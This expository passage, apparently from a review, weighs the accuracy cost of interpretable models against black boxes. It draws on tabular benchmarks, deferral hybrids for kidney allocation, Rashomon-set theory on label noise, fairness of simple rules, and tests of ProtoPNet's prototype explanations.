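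2. For each feature, sort the cases into 20 bins by the feature's value, average the SHAP values in each bin, and join the averages into a curve.
3. For a new case, read one number off each curve and add them all to a constant.

Suppose the constant is 0.30, the curve for age gives −0.05 for this applicant's age, and the curve for debt gives +0.12 for her debt. The rebuilt prediction is their sum, a 37% chance of default. The method adjusts only the constant to fit the data, so the result depends on the explanation, not on a second round of learning.

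Selbæk and Hammer tuned four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) and repeated everything on 20 random splits of 13 real datasets. Eight of the datasets have yes-or-no outcomes. AUC applies only to those eight, so the averages below must come from them.

| Predictor | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model, trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
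| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model, trained on the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The additive spline model is a GAM with smooth curves. A partial dependence curve shows, for each value of one feature, what the model's average prediction would be if every case had that value.

Selbæk and Hammer say that these results are some evidence against Rudin's advice. The black box is the most accurate predictor, and its SHAP curves contain almost as much information about the outcome as the GAM does, so a developer who keeps the black box and explains it gains accuracy and loses little information. They add that this does not settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit a model, contest its decisions and find out how to change them.

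They also prove that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive approximation to the black box. The approximation misses only interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more features together. The spline model also lacks interactions, so much of the black box's lead in accuracy probably comes from the interactions that these explanations leave out. Across all 13 datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs. A borrower whom the black box refused because of an interaction would get an explanation that omits it, whereas the spline model's curves are the whole model.

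The 0.017 gap may overstate how much accuracy interpretable models give up, because Selbæk and Hammer did not test an EBM, which can include pairwise terms that might have helped. It understates the loss for a developer who would pick the best of the four black boxes, because the table averages all four.

### Which interpretable model is the strongest?

A fair estimate of how much accuracy interpretable models give up requires the best interpretable model for the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is the widest search for that model, but it compares interpretable models only with each other, so it cannot show how much less accurate any of them is than a black box.

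On its 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, the models differed clearly. EBMs ranked first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), IGANN, and a regression on products and powers of the features. Ordinary linear regression, decision trees and the remaining methods ranked lower. The difference between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant, even though a formula can be much shorter than a set of curves. Symbolic regression did best on small datasets, and its relative performance declined as datasets grew, apparently because its bias toward short formulas kept it from using the extra data.

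On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight advantage, naive Bayes (which treats features as independent within each class) did badly, and the other models were hard to tell apart. A dataset's size, balance and shape predicted which model would perform best for regression, but not for classification. A developer with a yes-or-no outcome therefore has to train several interpretable models and compare them.

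The team also tested the regression models on outcomes outside the training range, by holding back one quarter of the range at a time. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while decision trees and the regression on products and powers fell in the ranking.

### Leaderboards and tabular foundation models

Interpretable models' strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN. Developers train such a network once, on a huge number of mostly synthetic tables. A user then gives it the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and it returns predictions without further training, using a computation that no one can read.

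*TabArena* (2025) introduced a leaderboard that includes both these networks and EBMs. It covers 51 datasets and ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the leaderboard also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. *Position* (2026) lists the measures used to compute these scores: AUC for two classes, log loss for more than two, and root-mean-square error for regression.

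Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the standings of 99 entries from October 2026:

| Method | Elo, all datasets | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1957 | 1920 | 2395 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1859 | 1845 | 2144 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | 1411 | 1416 | 1515 | 17.1% |
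| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1254 | 1302 | 1150 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1209 | 1225 | 1212 | 20.8% |
| EBM, default settings | 1192 | 1245 | 1043 | 22.2% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 1070 | 435 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, Kumo-Tabular should beat the best EBM entry on about 98% of datasets, but the margins are more modest. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, its error on this scale is 0.100, and an improvability of 20.6% means the best method has an AUC of about 0.921. That comparison is harsh on the EBM because the best method is chosen from 99 entries separately for each dataset, after the results are known. For single methods, the same rough arithmetic gives about 0.917 for Kumo-Tabular and 0.904 for LightGBM. An EBM's AUC is thus less than half a point below that of tuned boosted trees and one or two points below that of the newest networks.

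The accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models is widest in regression, where linear models nearly always come last and even EBMs rank below default XGBoost. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* likewise found clearer differences between models in regression. In classification, EBMs rank alongside the older black-box models.

The "tuned and ensembled" EBM entry also somewhat overstates the accuracy of interpretable models, because it combines several EBMs trained with different settings, and a reader would have to follow all of them to understand a prediction. A single tuned EBM has a rating of 1220.

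In June 2025, the best EBM entry in *TabArena* had a rating of 1292, and a tuned neural network called RealMLP led with 1569. EBMs have since stayed at about the same level, while the gap to the top has grown from under 300 points to about 700. Three reports from the autumn of 2026 each rank a different foundation model first. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks its TabPFN-3.5-Thinking variant first, Cheng and colleagues rank Kumo-Tabular first, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) ranks LimiX-2-1016 first, 27 points ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

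These results weaken the claim that interpretable models give up no accuracy on tabular data. They don't refute Rudin's narrower claim about noisy decisions such as parole, because a leaderboard average mixes such problems with others where the outcome is highly predictable. Using neural networks to help build GAMs may also narrow the gap a little. Jia and colleagues, for example, used TabPFN to choose a GAM's interactions.

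TabArena's datasets also suit random splitting into training and test cases, but many real problems do not. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets that adds tables containing text and tasks where a model must predict later periods or unseen groups, such as new patients. Cheng and colleagues' standings for it include linear models but no EBM, so the best-performing interpretable family has not yet been tested on this harder benchmark. On its classification datasets, the best linear model (949) ranked just below a tuned random forest (962) and far below Kumo-Tabular (1405).

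### Sending hard cases elsewhere

A developer can also build a hybrid, in which an interpretable model decides the clear cases and passes the others to a black box or a person.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built one for donated kidneys. US coordinators offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while the coordinators wait for someone to accept it. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators can offer a kidney out of sequence to place it faster, but doing so skips patients with higher priority.

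The hybrid estimates the probability p that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Pollack and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and 0.5 for needlessly taking a kidney out. The average penalty is therefore 1 − p for leaving a kidney in the queue and 0.5p for taking it out, so it should stay if p is at least 2/3.

Two readable models, a CART tree and a set of 80 rules selected from a random forest, estimate the acceptance rate p. Each gives a 99% confidence interval for p and decides only when the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. If only one model decides, its decision is final. If both abstain or they disagree, XGBoost decides, standing in for an expert in this study.

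| Who decides | Share of 21,574 test kidneys | Average cost, XGBoost alone | Average cost, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readable models | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| The tree only | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
| The rules only | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| XGBoost | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143 |

Readable rules thus decided 93.5% of cases. The cost was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's, and accuracy was 80.2%, against 81.5% for XGBoost. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14% of kidneys on which only one readable model was confident. The models' confidence identifies these cases, and if they also went to XGBoost, readable rules would still decide 79% of cases and the extra cost would fall to roughly 3%.

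The accuracy losses are measured against past acceptance decisions, some of which may have been mistakes. Because the rules were readable, Pollack and colleagues could use an AI agent to compare all 113 rules in use with the medical literature. The agent recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned kidneys with acute injury, which have been hard to place but which recent studies suggest can work well after transplantation. Physicians still have to check these suggestions. If they agree with them, a model that imitates the old refusals more closely will look more accurate but give worse advice.

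Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, generalise the idea. Each leaf of their tree either gives a prediction or defers to a black box, and training minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × share of cases deferred + γ × number of leaves

A leaf defers to the black box when the black box's error rate on that leaf's cases, plus λ, is below the error rate of the leaf's own best answer. For example, if the leaf would be wrong on 20% of its cases and the black box on 10%, the leaf defers as long as λ is less than 0.10. Raising λ makes the tree decide more cases itself.

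On 15 datasets, Schwartz and colleagues compared an exact search for the best such tree with two faster methods. One grows an ordinary CART tree and then chooses which leaves should defer. It did almost as well as the others, so developers can use standard software. To explain this, they prove that if the black box is equally accurate everywhere and CART has found the best ordinary tree, with error R, choosing the deferring leaves afterwards adds at most R(1 − 2R) to the lowest achievable error. This bound never exceeds 12.5 percentage points, and the actual differences were far smaller.

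The hybrids' accuracy fell slowly as the trees classified a larger share of the cases. The hybrids were right on 85% to 86% of test cases when the trees were chosen to classify at least a quarter of the cases, and on 83% to 84% when the trees were chosen to classify at least three quarters. These averages exclude three artificial problems on which greedy trees are known to fail, and the two largest datasets, on which the exact search ran out of memory.

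### What skews the comparisons

Weak baselines can make the accuracy lost to interpretability look too large or too small. Breiman's CART trees made the loss look large, and a random forest at default settings, which has a rating of only 1000 on TabArena, would now make it look like zero.

Unequal tuning matters just as much. On TabArena, tuned EBMs score 1254, ahead of LightGBM with default settings (1184) but behind tuned LightGBM (1411), so a study that tuned only the EBMs would rank them higher. Comparisons between interpretable models have the same weakness. The paper that introduced IGANN found that IGANN could outperform EBMs, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* attributes this to a setting that prevented the EBMs from using pairwise terms.

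The accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model varies widely between datasets, and averages can hide this. On BeyondArena's classification tasks, the best linear entry and a tuned random forest have nearly the same average rank (29.4 and 28.9), but their harmonic mean ranks, which give extra weight to high places, are 16.6 and 22.0. The linear model therefore comes near the top more often, and it must also do very badly more often to end up with the same average. A developer may lose no accuracy by choosing a linear model for a problem that is close to linear, but may lose a great deal on other problems.

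Average accuracy can also hide large losses for small groups. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that GAMs using very few features can miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups. Suppose 2% of patients have an unusual condition, and dropping one feature cuts the model's accuracy for them from 80% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points, which most researchers would call negligible. The paper also found that equally accurate GAMs can show contradictory effects for the same feature, so equal accuracy does not mean that any of them will do.

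### Does one AUC point matter?

The same gap can seem trivial or serious depending on how a study reports it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, and recommends starting with simple models. The averages in Selbæk and Hammer's study are consistent with this. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The black box improved on that by 0.417 and the spline model by 0.400, which is 96% of the black box's improvement. The linear model achieved 92%. But out of 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box misranks 83 and the spline model misranks 100, or 20% more.

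A small study often cannot detect a difference of 0.01 in AUC. With 500 positive and 500 negative test cases and an AUC near 0.9, the measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.01. Testing both models on the same cases reduces the noise in the difference, but a hospital with a few hundred records may still be unable to tell which model is better.

When a model makes thousands of decisions, even a small accuracy gap can affect many people. The test set included 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone unused. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement and the hybrid 1,920, a difference of 159 kidneys from an accuracy gap of 1.3 points. Some of those kidneys would still not have been transplanted, and out-of-sequence offers bypass patients who have waited longer. Whether 159 extra flags justify using a model that nobody can check depends on how many errors like the acute-injury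 rules a reviewer would have caught in the readable hybrid.

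## Why might a simple model match a complex one?

On many tables of data about people, a short rule list or a small tree predicts about as well as far more complicated models. Rudin and several co-authors argue that this happens because randomness in the outcomes leaves many models about equally accurate, and when there are many good models, at least one is likely to be simple.

### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

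Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Here L̂(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest average loss, and θ is the chosen margin. If the best tree of depth 4 misclassifies 30% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree of depth 4 that misclassifies at most 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set:

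Rashomon ratio = size of R(F, θ) / size of F

Size means a count when the class is finite and a volume when the models have continuous weights.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses the same idea to define the trade-off, which arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Whether it arises therefore depends partly on the margin θ. A developer who sets θ at 0.05 will find an interpretable model in the set more often than one who sets it at 0.001, because the larger margin counts models up to five percentage points less accurate as accurate enough.

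A Rashomon set can contain very different models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of model on the FICO lending data. Test accuracy varied little, from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for a readable two-layer model, and a tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. Yet scrambling the feature that summarises other risk scores raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% and the two-layer model's loss by only 1%.

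### A simple model inside a ball of good ones

The existence argument is easiest to follow for yes-or-no predictions. Let the distance between two models be the share of cases on which they disagree. Two models that disagree on 1% of cases have error rates that differ by at most one percentage point. Suppose θ is 0.02 and every good network is within a distance of 0.01 of some small tree.

1. Take any network whose error is within one point of the best.
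2. The small tree near it has an error within two points of the best, so the tree belongs to the Rashomon set.
3. Take another such network that disagrees with the first on more than 2% of cases. No tree can be within 1% of both, so this network has a different tree near it.
4. The set therefore contains at least as many small trees as there are networks of this kind that all differ from each other by more than 2%.

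Semenova and colleagues prove a general version with two main assumptions. The loss must be Lipschitz, meaning that the losses of two models differ by at most K times the distance between them, and every model in the complex class's Rashomon set must have a simple model within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain balls of radius δ, where a ball is all the models within δ of a central one, then each ball contains a simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as separate balls.

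The argument depends mostly on the closeness assumption. When K × δ is no larger than θ, the simple model nearest to the best complex one is in the Rashomon set, even if few other good models exist. The size of the set then affects only how many simple models it contains. When simple models are further apart, size also affects whether the set contains any, because some region of good models must be wide enough to hold a whole ball.

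Rudin and colleagues consider closeness a reasonable assumption, since shallow trees approximate deeper ones and trees can approximate any function. But a close approximation may need very many leaves. Semenova and colleagues list a result showing that, for functions that are constant on each of N fixed pieces of a d-dimensional space, the guaranteed distance from a smooth function shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). With ten features, halving that distance takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many pieces.

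A second theorem assumes that the simple models are a random sample of the complex class, instead of assuming that they lie close to its good models. Suppose the complex class has 100,000 models, 1% of them good, and the simple class is a random sample of 526. The probability that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random. Good models are also far rarer in practice. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which even large Rashomon sets made up about 10⁻³⁷ percent of the class. A random sample would need more than 10³⁹ models to have a good chance of including one from such a set. A "large" Rashomon set is therefore a reason to expect a simple model in it only if simple models lie close to the good complex ones.

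Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data, so they suggest an indirect test: run several different standard algorithms and compare their accuracy. If they all predict about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and it may be worth looking for a simple model. This is a useful hint, but the algorithms could also be equally accurate because they all miss the same pattern.

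On all 52 datasets the team examined, the ratio followed the same course as the models became more complex. At first, the best training error fell while the ratio held steady or rose. Then the error barely changed while the ratio fell. The level of complexity at this turning point was often a good choice.

### Noise shrinks the gap between two models

Suppose a complex model is wrong on 6% of cases and a simple one on 10%, and someone then flips each label at random with probability ρ = 0.3. A prediction now counts as wrong if it was wrong and the label stayed the same, or if it was right and the label flipped. An error rate of e therefore becomes

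e′ = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

The simple model's error rate rises to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 34%, and the complex model's to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 32.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.6. On 1,000 test cases, an error rate of 34% has a standard error of √(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points, which is about as large as the gap. If both models are tested on the same cases, the standard error of the difference is between 0.6 and 1.3 points, depending on how often the models disagree, so the gap may or may not be distinguishable from chance.

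Rudin described this effect in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, saying that noise makes it statistically harder to tell simple models from complex ones. But two models can be hard to tell apart without being equally good. The complex model here is still 1.6 points better, and how much that matters in practice depends on the source of the noise. If the randomness is in the world, such as whether a released prisoner finds a job, the complex model can gain only 1.6 points. If clerks recorded the wrong outcomes, the complex model is still right about what really happened in 4% more cases, and the faulty test labels hide most of its advantage. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts both chance events and clerical errors as label noise, and cites estimates that real datasets have label noise rates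 between 8% and 38.5%.

### From noise to simpler models in four steps

Semenova and colleagues describe a path from noisy labels to simple models. They prove some of its steps and support others with experiments.

| Step | What they prove | What they find on datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Noise raises the variance of the loss | True for uniform label flips and for some uneven kinds of noise | – |
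| 2. Generalization worsens | An upper limit on the gap between true and training error rises with the variance | The gap between training and held-out accuracy grows with added noise (4 datasets) |
| 3. Analysts choose a simpler class | – | Cross-validation selects shallower CART trees and smaller boosted ensembles |
| 4. The Rashomon ratio grows | True for fully grown trees, under two assumptions | The ratio is larger for simpler trees and linear models (19 datasets) |

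For step 1, a prediction's loss is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the loss of a model with error rate e has variance e(1 − e). In the example above, the variance of the simple model's loss rises from 0.09 to 0.224.

Step 2 uses the true Rashomon set, which contains the models that are nearly the best on the whole population instead of the training sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in it satisfies

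true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √[(2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ)]

Here δ is a small probability, n is the number of training cases, |R| is the number of models in the set, and σ² is the largest loss variance of any model in the set. With 1,000 cases, a million good models and δ = 0.05, increasing σ² from 0.09 to 0.224 raises the limit from 6.6 to 9.8 points. The actual gap may not grow when its upper limit does, so this step also depends on the experiments.

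For step 3, Semenova and colleagues simulated an analyst who uses cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. As they flipped more labels, shallower trees performed best.

In step 4, the ratio grows because adding a level to a class of trees creates bad trees faster than good ones. The proof assumes that each leaf of every good tree classifies at least θ × n more cases correctly than incorrectly. With 1,000 cases and θ = 0.01, the difference must be at least ten. The proof also assumes that some features are too weak to produce a good tree on their own.

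The ratio compares each model only with the best of its own class, so a large ratio does not mean that a simple class is as accurate as a complex one. A class of equally bad models, for example, has a ratio of 1. The analyst compares the two classes in step 3 and finds that the simpler one predicts held-out cases at least as well.

Noise also enlarges the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same. When labels are flipped at rate ρ = 0.3, a model that was 5 points behind the best is on average only 2 points behind, so a 2-point margin now includes it. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of labels in 12 datasets and found that the number of good depth-4 trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to the size of the set is mostly experimental.

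Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculate how much simpler the best model becomes. If a developer minimises error plus λ times the model's size, random flips change the total to

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × error + λ × size

Subtracting ρ and dividing by 1 − 2ρ shows that the best model is the one the developer would choose on the unflipped labels with a penalty of λ/(1 − 2ρ). At λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, the penalty rises to 0.025, so each leaf of a tree must reduce the error on the unflipped labels by at least 2.5 percentage points instead of one.

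Boner and colleagues prove that the new optimum is either as complex as before or simpler, and that if it is simpler, it is also less accurate on the unflipped labels. If λ is zero, the flips do not change which model is best. This result holds for the whole population, or for the average over all possible flips, so any advantage a simple model has in accuracy alone must come from the limited amount of data.

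### More data can bring the gap back

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on which models a developer may choose, however people define readability. The error on new cases has two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error any allowed model could achieve. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model with limited data. As with the CORELS penalty on extra rules, the restriction can never lower approximation error but can lower estimation error.

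Suppose the approximation error is 28% for a complex class and 30% for a readable one, and estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases:

| Training cases | Complex class | Readable class |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% + 4% = 32% | 30% + 1% = 31% |
| 50,000 | 28% + 0.4% = 28.4% | 30% + 0.1% = 30.1% |

Even if accuracy were all that mattered, a hospital with 500 records should choose the readable class, while a national registry with 50,000 would lose 1.7 points of accuracy by doing so. More test data also exposes gaps that noise had hidden. In the example with flipped labels, 100,000 test cases would reduce the standard error of a rate to 0.15 points, a tenth of the 1.6-point gap. If the two classes have the same approximation error, however, no amount of data will create a gap. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that restricting the class can raise accuracy, lower it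 or leave it unchanged, which explains why studies have reported all three outcomes.

### Finding the simple model

A simple model can be hard to find even when we can prove it exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of short rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "over 60 and a smoker". No algorithm can learn every such rule in a reasonable time and state it in this form, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists believe.

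A less readable version of the same rule is easy to learn. Any such rule is equivalent to a long list of requirements, each met when at least one of three conditions holds. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 40 basic conditions and 40³ = 64,000 ordered triples of them. An algorithm can start with all 64,000 requirements and delete each one that a positive case violates. The resulting model may be accurate, but it would be too long to read comfortably.

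Finding even one optimal tree is NP-hard, and Heile and colleagues cite a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4 on 20 features. Their program, PRAXIS, lists nearly all the good trees without checking most of the others. For each possible split, it quickly builds one fairly good tree on each side and adds up their errors and penalties. If the total is too high for the Rashomon set, PRAXIS drops the split. Otherwise, it explores both sides in the same way. It can miss a good tree if its quick estimate is too high, but in the team's tests it regularly recovered almost the whole set.

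PRAXIS's running time is at most proportional to the number of good trees times a polynomial in the numbers of cases, features and levels. Exact methods can need exponential time for each tree they list. CART can't replace these methods because, as Rudin and colleagues report, it rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different samples of the data.

### Equally accurate models can disagree about a person

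The noise that makes room for a simple model also makes room for conflicting ones. Semenova and colleagues measure this conflict by pattern diversity, the average share of cases on which two good models' predictions differ, counting models with identical predictions only once. It equals

(2/n) Σ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the share of the distinct sets of predictions that are right about case i. Diversity is zero when all the models agree and reaches one half when they split evenly on every case.

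Semenova and colleagues prove that diversity cannot exceed 2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ, where e is the lowest training error. At θ = 0.01, this limit rises from 15% when e is 6% to 46% when e is 32.4%. Actual diversity can be much lower than the limit. In their experiments, diversity rose with noise on most datasets but stayed about the same on two, including FICO's.

This means that the board could have used an equally accurate model that gave the prisoner the opposite prediction, as happened with the two CORELS lists for a 23-year-old. Choosing a network would not solve the problem, because its prediction would be just as arbitrary and harder to question. Rudin and colleagues see an opportunity, because a developer can search the Rashomon set for a model that is also fairer or that never lowers the predicted risk when the number of prior offences goes up. The search helps only after someone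 has decided, on grounds other than accuracy, which of these properties matters most.

### Simple rules can be improved in both efficiency and equity

Simplicity can also have drawbacks when there is plenty of data. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) imagine a college that ranks applicants and admits those at the top. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. An applicant's value depends only on her features, not her group, but members of D are less likely to have the features associated with high value. A rule is simple if it sorts applicants into cells by some features while ignoring others, as a decision tree does, and ranks each cell by its average value. Efficiency is the average value of the admitted applicants, and equity is the share of them who come from D.

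Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple admission rule, there is another rule that is at least as efficient and at least as equitable at every admission rate, and better on both measures at some rate.

Suppose the college has 50 places and ignores essays, so 100 applicants with high grades share the top cell. The college chooses at random within a cell. Applicants with strong essays have a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. Sixty of the 80 applicants from A and 8 of the 20 from D have strong essays.

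| Rule | Average value of those admitted | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| One cell for all 100 | 0.68 | 20% |
| The 8 strong essays from D first, then everyone else | 0.71 | 27% |
| Group A first, without reading essays | 0.75 | 0% |
| All strong essays first | 1.00 | 12% |

The second rule is the kind of improvement the theorem guarantees. The third rule illustrates another of their results, that simplification can create a reason to discriminate. Without essays, the average value is 0.75 in group A and 0.40 in group D, so a college that cares only about efficiency does better by ranking group A first. Once the college reads the essays, an applicant's group gives it no further information.

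The fourth rule ranks everyone by true value but admits a smaller share of D than the simple rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example. So the theorem shows only that some more complicated rule would be both fairer and more efficient, not that an accurate black box would be fairer than a short tree. That more complicated rule may have to treat the two groups differently, which the law sometimes forbids.

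The theorem also assumes that the college knows the true value of every combination of features. This removes estimation error, which is what gives simple models their advantage on noisy data. A college that had seen only eight earlier students from D with strong essays could not be sure that moving such applicants to the top would help. The theorem further assumes that distinct sets of applicants never have exactly the same average value, apart from applicants who differ only in group. This excludes the case in which the ignored feature makes no difference and could be left out without loss.

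### Noisy tasks, noise-free tasks and imitation

Rudin separates noise-free prediction tasks, where the input determines the label, from noisy ones, where it doesn't. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is noise-free. Predicting a prisoner's behavior is noisy, because two prisoners with identical records may behave differently. She says that complex neural networks dominate in computer vision and language, which she counts as noise-free, but have brought little improvement on many noisy problems. She adds that there may be fewer equally good models when there is no noise. If so, her argument gives less reason to expect a simple one among them.

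Dziugaite and colleagues describe another reason why simple models may do worse on noise-free tasks. Estimation error usually shrinks in proportion to √(C/m), where C measures the flexibility of the class and m is the number of training cases. If the class can get almost every case right, the error can shrink in proportion to C/m instead. With 10,000 cases and C = 100, this reduces the estimation error from 10% to 1%, ignoring constants. A simple class with C = 25 that cannot get close to zero error has an estimation error of 5%. The complex class can then have lower estimation error as well as lower approximation error.

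Rudin's division doesn't always hold. Pretrained networks now lead the benchmarks for tabular data, although the benchmark averages combine noisy tasks with predictable ones. Large language models predict the next word better than small ones, even though the preceding text seldom determines it, because there is so much text to learn from. The amount of data therefore matters as well as the noise. Many methods also do well on some noise-free tasks because the classes are far apart. Rudin and colleagues give the handwritten digits of MNIST as an example, though the soft decision tree that Frosst and Hinton trained on the MNIST labels made seven times as many errors as their network.

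When a simple model is trained to imitate an existing one, its labels are the outputs of a fixed function, so they contain no noise even if the original problem was noisy. Rudin and colleagues point out that a trade-off between simplicity and fit will then generally return. Suppose a network predicts a noisy yes-or-no outcome and is right 70% of the time for every kind of case. A tree that disagrees with the network on 10% of cases is ten points short of perfect fidelity but only four points less accurate.

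## Can image networks be built to be interpretable?

Rule lists and GAMs are readable because each of their features means something. A single pixel has no fixed meaning, since it may show a wing in one photograph and a branch in the next. A rule such as "if pixel 3,041 is bright, predict sparrow" is therefore easy to check but explains nothing, so sparsity alone can't make an image model readable. Its developers must supply larger units that people recognise, usually parts of training images or named concepts such as wing colour. A neural network computes these units, and a simpler final stage combines them. Object recognition is nearly noise-free, so there is less reason to expect readable models to match the best networks here than on noisy tabular data.

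### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. Rudin was a member of the team. To identify one of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet takes four steps:

1. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of cells called a feature map. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing one region.
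2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with 2,000 stored lists of the same length, ten for each species. These are the prototypes.
3. It converts the squared distance d² between a cell and a prototype into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

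For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype of a head from the same species scored 3.954 (a squared distance of about 0.02), and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447 (about 0.31). A user can view each prototype beside the matching part of the new photograph and see how many points the match contributed.

Training has three stages. The first uses gradient descent to adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The loss penalises wrong predictions, and is lower when each photograph has a cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to those of other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training photograph of its species, so that software can display it as part of a real picture. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if, among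 other conditions, the prototypes move only a little and the winning species leads by enough. The third stage refits the final weights and pushes those between a prototype and other species towards zero, which discourages reasoning such as "it is a sparrow because it lacks a woodpecker's head".

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the unconstrained network, using photographs cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet was more accurate in two cases, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate in four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. The best ProtoPNet classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly, and the best unconstrained network 82.3%. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best published results of the time. But the combined model has up to 6,000 prototypes for a reader to consider, and combining three unconstrained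 networks would probably have raised their accuracy too.

### Similar to the network, different to a person

The final sum is easy to follow, but the similarity scores come from convolutional layers that nobody can interpret. A user who sees two matching patches will assume they match for a reason a person would give, such as beak shape. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this assumption with two experiments in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021).

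In the first, they altered small areas of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. ProtoPNet still named the right species, but its prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach with a very high score.

In the second, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. The resulting networks gave high scores to sensible-looking matches in compressed test photographs. The scores fell sharply when they supplied the uncompressed originals, which look nearly the same to people. The scores had depended partly on compression marks, and a user could not have learned this from the displayed patches.

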